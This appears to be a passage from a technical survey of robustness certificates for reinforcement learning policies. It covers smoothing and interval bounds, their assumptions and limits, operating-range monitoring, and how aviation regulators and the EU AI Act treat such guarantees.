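The bound on the failure rate applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose that after a shift, the transition probabilities differ by at most 0.001 in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of next states. Now imagine running the old and new environments side by side with the same policy, matching their random outcomes as often as possible. At each step, the two runs can stay together with a probability of at least 0.999. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this argument, known as a coupling, in its proofs. The runs stay identical for 500 steps with a probability of at least 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so

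failure rate after the shift ≤ failure rate before it + 0.39.

A policy with a certified failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might fail in almost two runs out of five after a small change in its environment. For example, if the floor changes so that every step carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a fall, a robot that never fell in testing will fall in 39 per cent of 500-step runs. Keeping the increase in the failure rate below 0.001 would allow the transition probabilities at each step to change by only about 2 in a million.

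Most small shifts do far less damage, and for many of them the bound is useless. In the cart-pole formula, the current state and action determine the next state exactly, so a slightly longer pole leads to a slightly different next state. The total variation distance is then 1, its maximum, however close the two states are. The bound therefore allows any failure rate, even if the extra length makes no practical difference.

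### Adding noise to the observations

Stronger guarantees exist for errors in what the agent observes. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, during training and deployment. The noise hides small errors because a pole angle of 3.0 degrees plus noise looks much like 3.1 degrees plus noise, so the policy responds to both in nearly the same way on average.

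Suppose the noisy agent reaches a target return with a probability of at least p. An attacker then adds an error ε_t to the observation at each step t, with a limit B on the total size:

√(|ε₁|² + |ε₂|² + …) ≤ B.

The agent still reaches the target with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If p is 0.95 and B equals σ, this is Φ(1.645 − 1), or 0.74. If B is twice σ, the guarantee falls to 0.36.

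The attacker may choose each error after seeing everything so far. In Pong, for example, it could save its whole budget for when the ball reaches the paddle. The proof holds for any network, but only if the environment responds to actions exactly as before. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the bound cannot be improved without knowing more about the task, because an attack achieves it exactly for some combinations of policy and environment.

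Applying the formula to every possible return gives a bound on the average return. Suppose a cart-pole agent always balances for at least 100 steps and reaches the maximum of 200 in 90 per cent of episodes. With B equal to σ, the formula lowers the 90 per cent to 61 per cent, so the guaranteed average is 100 + 0.61 × 100, or 161 steps. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, later obtained tighter bounds by solving an optimisation problem for the average directly. They also covered attackers who change a limited number of the agent's actions, up to ten per cart-pole episode in their tests.

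Because the budget covers the whole episode, lasting faults use it up quickly. If an angle sensor reads 2 degrees (0.035 radians) too high for 200 steps, the total error is 0.035 × √200, or about 0.49. With σ at 0.2 and p at 0.95, the guaranteed success rate is then 21 per cent, and over 500 steps it would be about 1 per cent. The agent may do much better, but the certificate no longer guarantees it. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not extend to long games, and their main Pong results cover a single point of play, which takes about 100 steps.

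More noise allows a larger budget but makes the task harder. A σ of 0.2 radians is about 11.5 degrees, and a cart-pole episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent's certified return is significantly lower than the return it can achieve without noise. The paper's method, CAMP, trains DQN to widen the gap between its highest and second-highest action values, so that an error is less likely to change the chosen action. At best, this doubled the certified return on the cart-pole task, while the gains on Atari games were smaller.

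CAMP took about twice as long to train on most tasks, for example 29.8 GPU hours instead of 14.6 on Freeway. When trained without noise, it performed about as well as ordinary training (195.8 against 199.5 in one cart-pole version and 200 against 199.9 in the other), so the method itself reduces performance little. However, a useful certificate requires training with noise, so these scores do not measure how much performance is lost to obtain one.

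### Following every possible error through a model

Interval methods calculate the range of outputs a network can produce when its inputs may be slightly wrong. Suppose the value of pushing left could be anywhere from 53 to 57, and the value of pushing right anywhere from 48 to 52. The ranges do not overlap, so no error of the permitted size can change the agent's choice. If they did overlap, either action would be possible and the analysis would have to follow both. With two possible actions at each of 100 steps, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ sequences to check.

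In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train agents to reduce harmful overlaps. They do not call this a "certified defense", because such training provides no certificate for data the network has not seen.

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) extended interval calculations to whole sequences of steps. Its method, CAROL, learns a model of the environment and passes ranges of states through the policy and the model in turn, a technique called abstract interpretation. In the paper's small example, the state starts at 1, the policy outputs whatever number it observes, and the reward and the next state both equal, on average, the state plus the action. Each observation can be wrong by up to 0.5.

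| Step | State | Observation | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

Without errors, the total reward would be 6. With them it is at least 4, and the table is the proof.

The ranges tend to grow. After a third step, the state in this example could be anywhere from 4.5 to 11.5. Intervals also don't capture how quantities are related. If the state is between 1 and 2 and the policy outputs its negative, their sum is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1.

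Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on simulated robots with observation errors of at most 1/255, or about 0.004. It could no longer certify good performance once the horizon reached 10 steps on Ant or 20 on HalfCheetah, where 20 steps is one second of a 1,000-step episode. CAROL is model-based, but its check also works on a model-free policy, given a separately learned model. Under this check, two robust versions of PPO, one from Oikarinen and colleagues, had much lower certified rewards than CAROL.

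A proof about the model is a proof about the real system only as far as the model is accurate. CAROL widens every predicted range by an error allowance ε, which it takes from the model's errors on held-out data. In the experiments, the allowance covered 90 per cent of cases. The theorem therefore subtracts a further term,

(1 − 0.9ᵀ) · C,

where T is the number of steps and C depends on how large the remaining errors can be and how fast they grow. At 10 steps, the factor in front of C is already 0.65. The reported worst-case rewards include the allowance but not this deduction. If a robot's leg becomes heavier, the measured allowance may be too small. Engineers could enlarge it to cover a range of masses, but the intervals would then grow even faster. Yang and colleagues leave changes in dynamics to future work.

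*Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) measures model error in calibration runs and uses a high quantile of it to bound how far the robot will stray from its planned path. The bound holds with a chosen probability if the calibration runs and later runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. Runs before and after a leg becomes heavier are not exchangeable, so the guarantee does not cover that change.

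### Whether certificates cover the failures seen in practice

The certificates differ in what they guarantee and what they assume:

| Certificate | Guarantee | Changes covered | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Those included in the tests | Independent runs, and the same conditions in use |
| Smoothing | Lower bound on success or average return | Observation errors (or changed actions) of limited total size | Same random noise in use, and an unchanged environment |
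| Intervals through a learned model | Lower bound on worst-case reward, so far over short periods | Observation errors of limited size at each step | The model's measured error still applies |
| Calibrated model error | Limit on straying from a path, with a chosen probability | Model errors like those in calibration | Exchangeable runs |

Most certificates do not cover the kinds of change behind the failures described earlier. When the opponent's paddle stops in Pong or the pole is longer, the agent's observations are correct but the environment behaves differently. Moving a coin or lava crossing changes the layout. Smoothing and CAROL both assume that only the observations are wrong. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* makes the same criticism of certified methods. Newer work such as *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under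 Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) still deals with bounded errors in the observed state. Mu and colleagues' bound for altered actions comes closer to covering a change in dynamics, but a weak motor affects every action, not just ten.

The certificate would also have to cover a large enough change. Shifting the image slightly reduced a pixel-based PPO agent's performance by 88 per cent. Such a shift is an observation error, but a large one by the measure used in smoothing. If it changes 5 per cent of the pixels in an 84-by-84 image by 100 of 255 brightness levels, the error by that measure is about 7.4 for a single frame. Wang and colleagues report improved certificates on Atari games for total errors of up to about 0.4 per episode.

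Even a bound that covers the change guarantees only the measured reward. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin could have been certified to earn high reward on its training levels. Tests with the coin moved would have revealed the problem, but only if the testers had thought to run them.

However, the certificates do address a real weakness, sensitivity to sensor errors. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of each reading's range raised the failure rate of GS and colleagues' simulated car from 4.6 to 74 per cent, while changing the car's mass and friction by 25 per cent had little effect. A guarantee against sensor errors would be valuable for an agent like this if it covered errors as large as that noise.

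### Declaring an operating range

If no certificate covers every condition, the developer can state where the policy is allowed to operate. Engineers call this range the operational design domain. A monitor then checks whether the agent is still inside it, and hands control to a backup if not. GS and colleagues map the range by repeating their 10,000 runs under different conditions. These are some of the results for the car:

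| Condition | Failures | Upper bound | Within the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.6% | 5.1% | No |
| Motor noise, 5% | 4.4% | 4.9% | Yes |
| Sensor noise, 5% | 74.1% | 75.1% | No |
| Mass and friction changed by up to 25% | 4.6–5.3% | 5.1–5.8% | No |
| Dynamics randomised, level 0.10 | 4.8% | 5.3% | No |
| Dynamics randomised, level 0.25 | 4.3% | 4.8% | Yes |
| Dynamics randomised, level 0.50 | 5.3% | 5.8% | No |

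Taken literally, the results allow the car to drive with noisy motors but not with perfect ones. The true failure rate is so close to the limit that chance decided which conditions passed, so the noise probably did not help. A policy with a wider margin, such as that of the cost-limited four-legged robot with its upper bound of 1 per cent, would be less likely to produce such gaps in its operating range. All the results also come from one trained policy per algorithm, so they certify those policies and not the training methods.

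The researchers also tested what they call adversarial noise, but the test does not establish a worst-case guarantee. The car failed in less than 5 per cent of runs with adversarial sensor disturbances of up to 6 per cent, but in 56 per cent of runs with evenly distributed random noise at the 5 per cent level. A true worst-case attacker could copy the random noise, so either this attack was weak or the two kinds of noise were measured on different scales.

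With monitoring, the overall failure rate is at most

the certified rate inside the range + the chance of leaving the range unnoticed + the chance of failing after the backup takes over.

If these are 5, 2 and 1 per cent, the total is at most 8 per cent. This improves on a test result with no stated range, because a heavier load or a noisier sensor now triggers a response. The improvement depends on the monitor measuring the right things. A monitor that checked only request rates, for example, would have missed the sudden traffic spike in the computing-resources tests.

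The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of quantities varied. Testing five quantities at three levels each takes 243 combinations, or 2.43 million runs at 10,000 per combination. Even then, the results do not establish anything definite about the values in between. For simple controllers, a calculated stability margin can cover a continuous range, but such margins are hard to obtain for deep networks.

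### What regulators ask for

Under aviation safety targets, a catastrophic failure in a large aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of 3/n, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aviation authorities therefore also examine how a system was designed and what happens when parts of it fail.

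The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in 2024, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. Under this guidance, developers should define the operational design domain, give measurable bounds on how well the model generalises, and monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain. This is close to the declared range with monitoring described above. But the paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning, not reinforcement learning, and EASA assumes that the model is frozen before approval. EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

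The 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses. A policy with frozen weights would count as learned AI, however it was trained. The roadmap sets out principles and plans, not detailed requirements, so it includes no specific procedure for approving a reinforcement learning policy.

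Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their environment, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. The article sets no maximum failure rate and requires no particular kind of proof. It applies based on what a system is used for, regardless of how the system learned, so it can cover reinforcement learning. It mostly doesn't apply directly to civil aviation, because the Act leaves those requirements to aviation law.

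An amendment postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as some safety components of critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Of these documents, only the AI Act sets binding rules for learning after deployment. Article 15 requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning do not need a new conformity assessment if the provider planned and documented them in the original one. Larger changes can require a new assessment. A failure bound from testing does not cover even planned changes, because each update produces a policy that nobody has tested.
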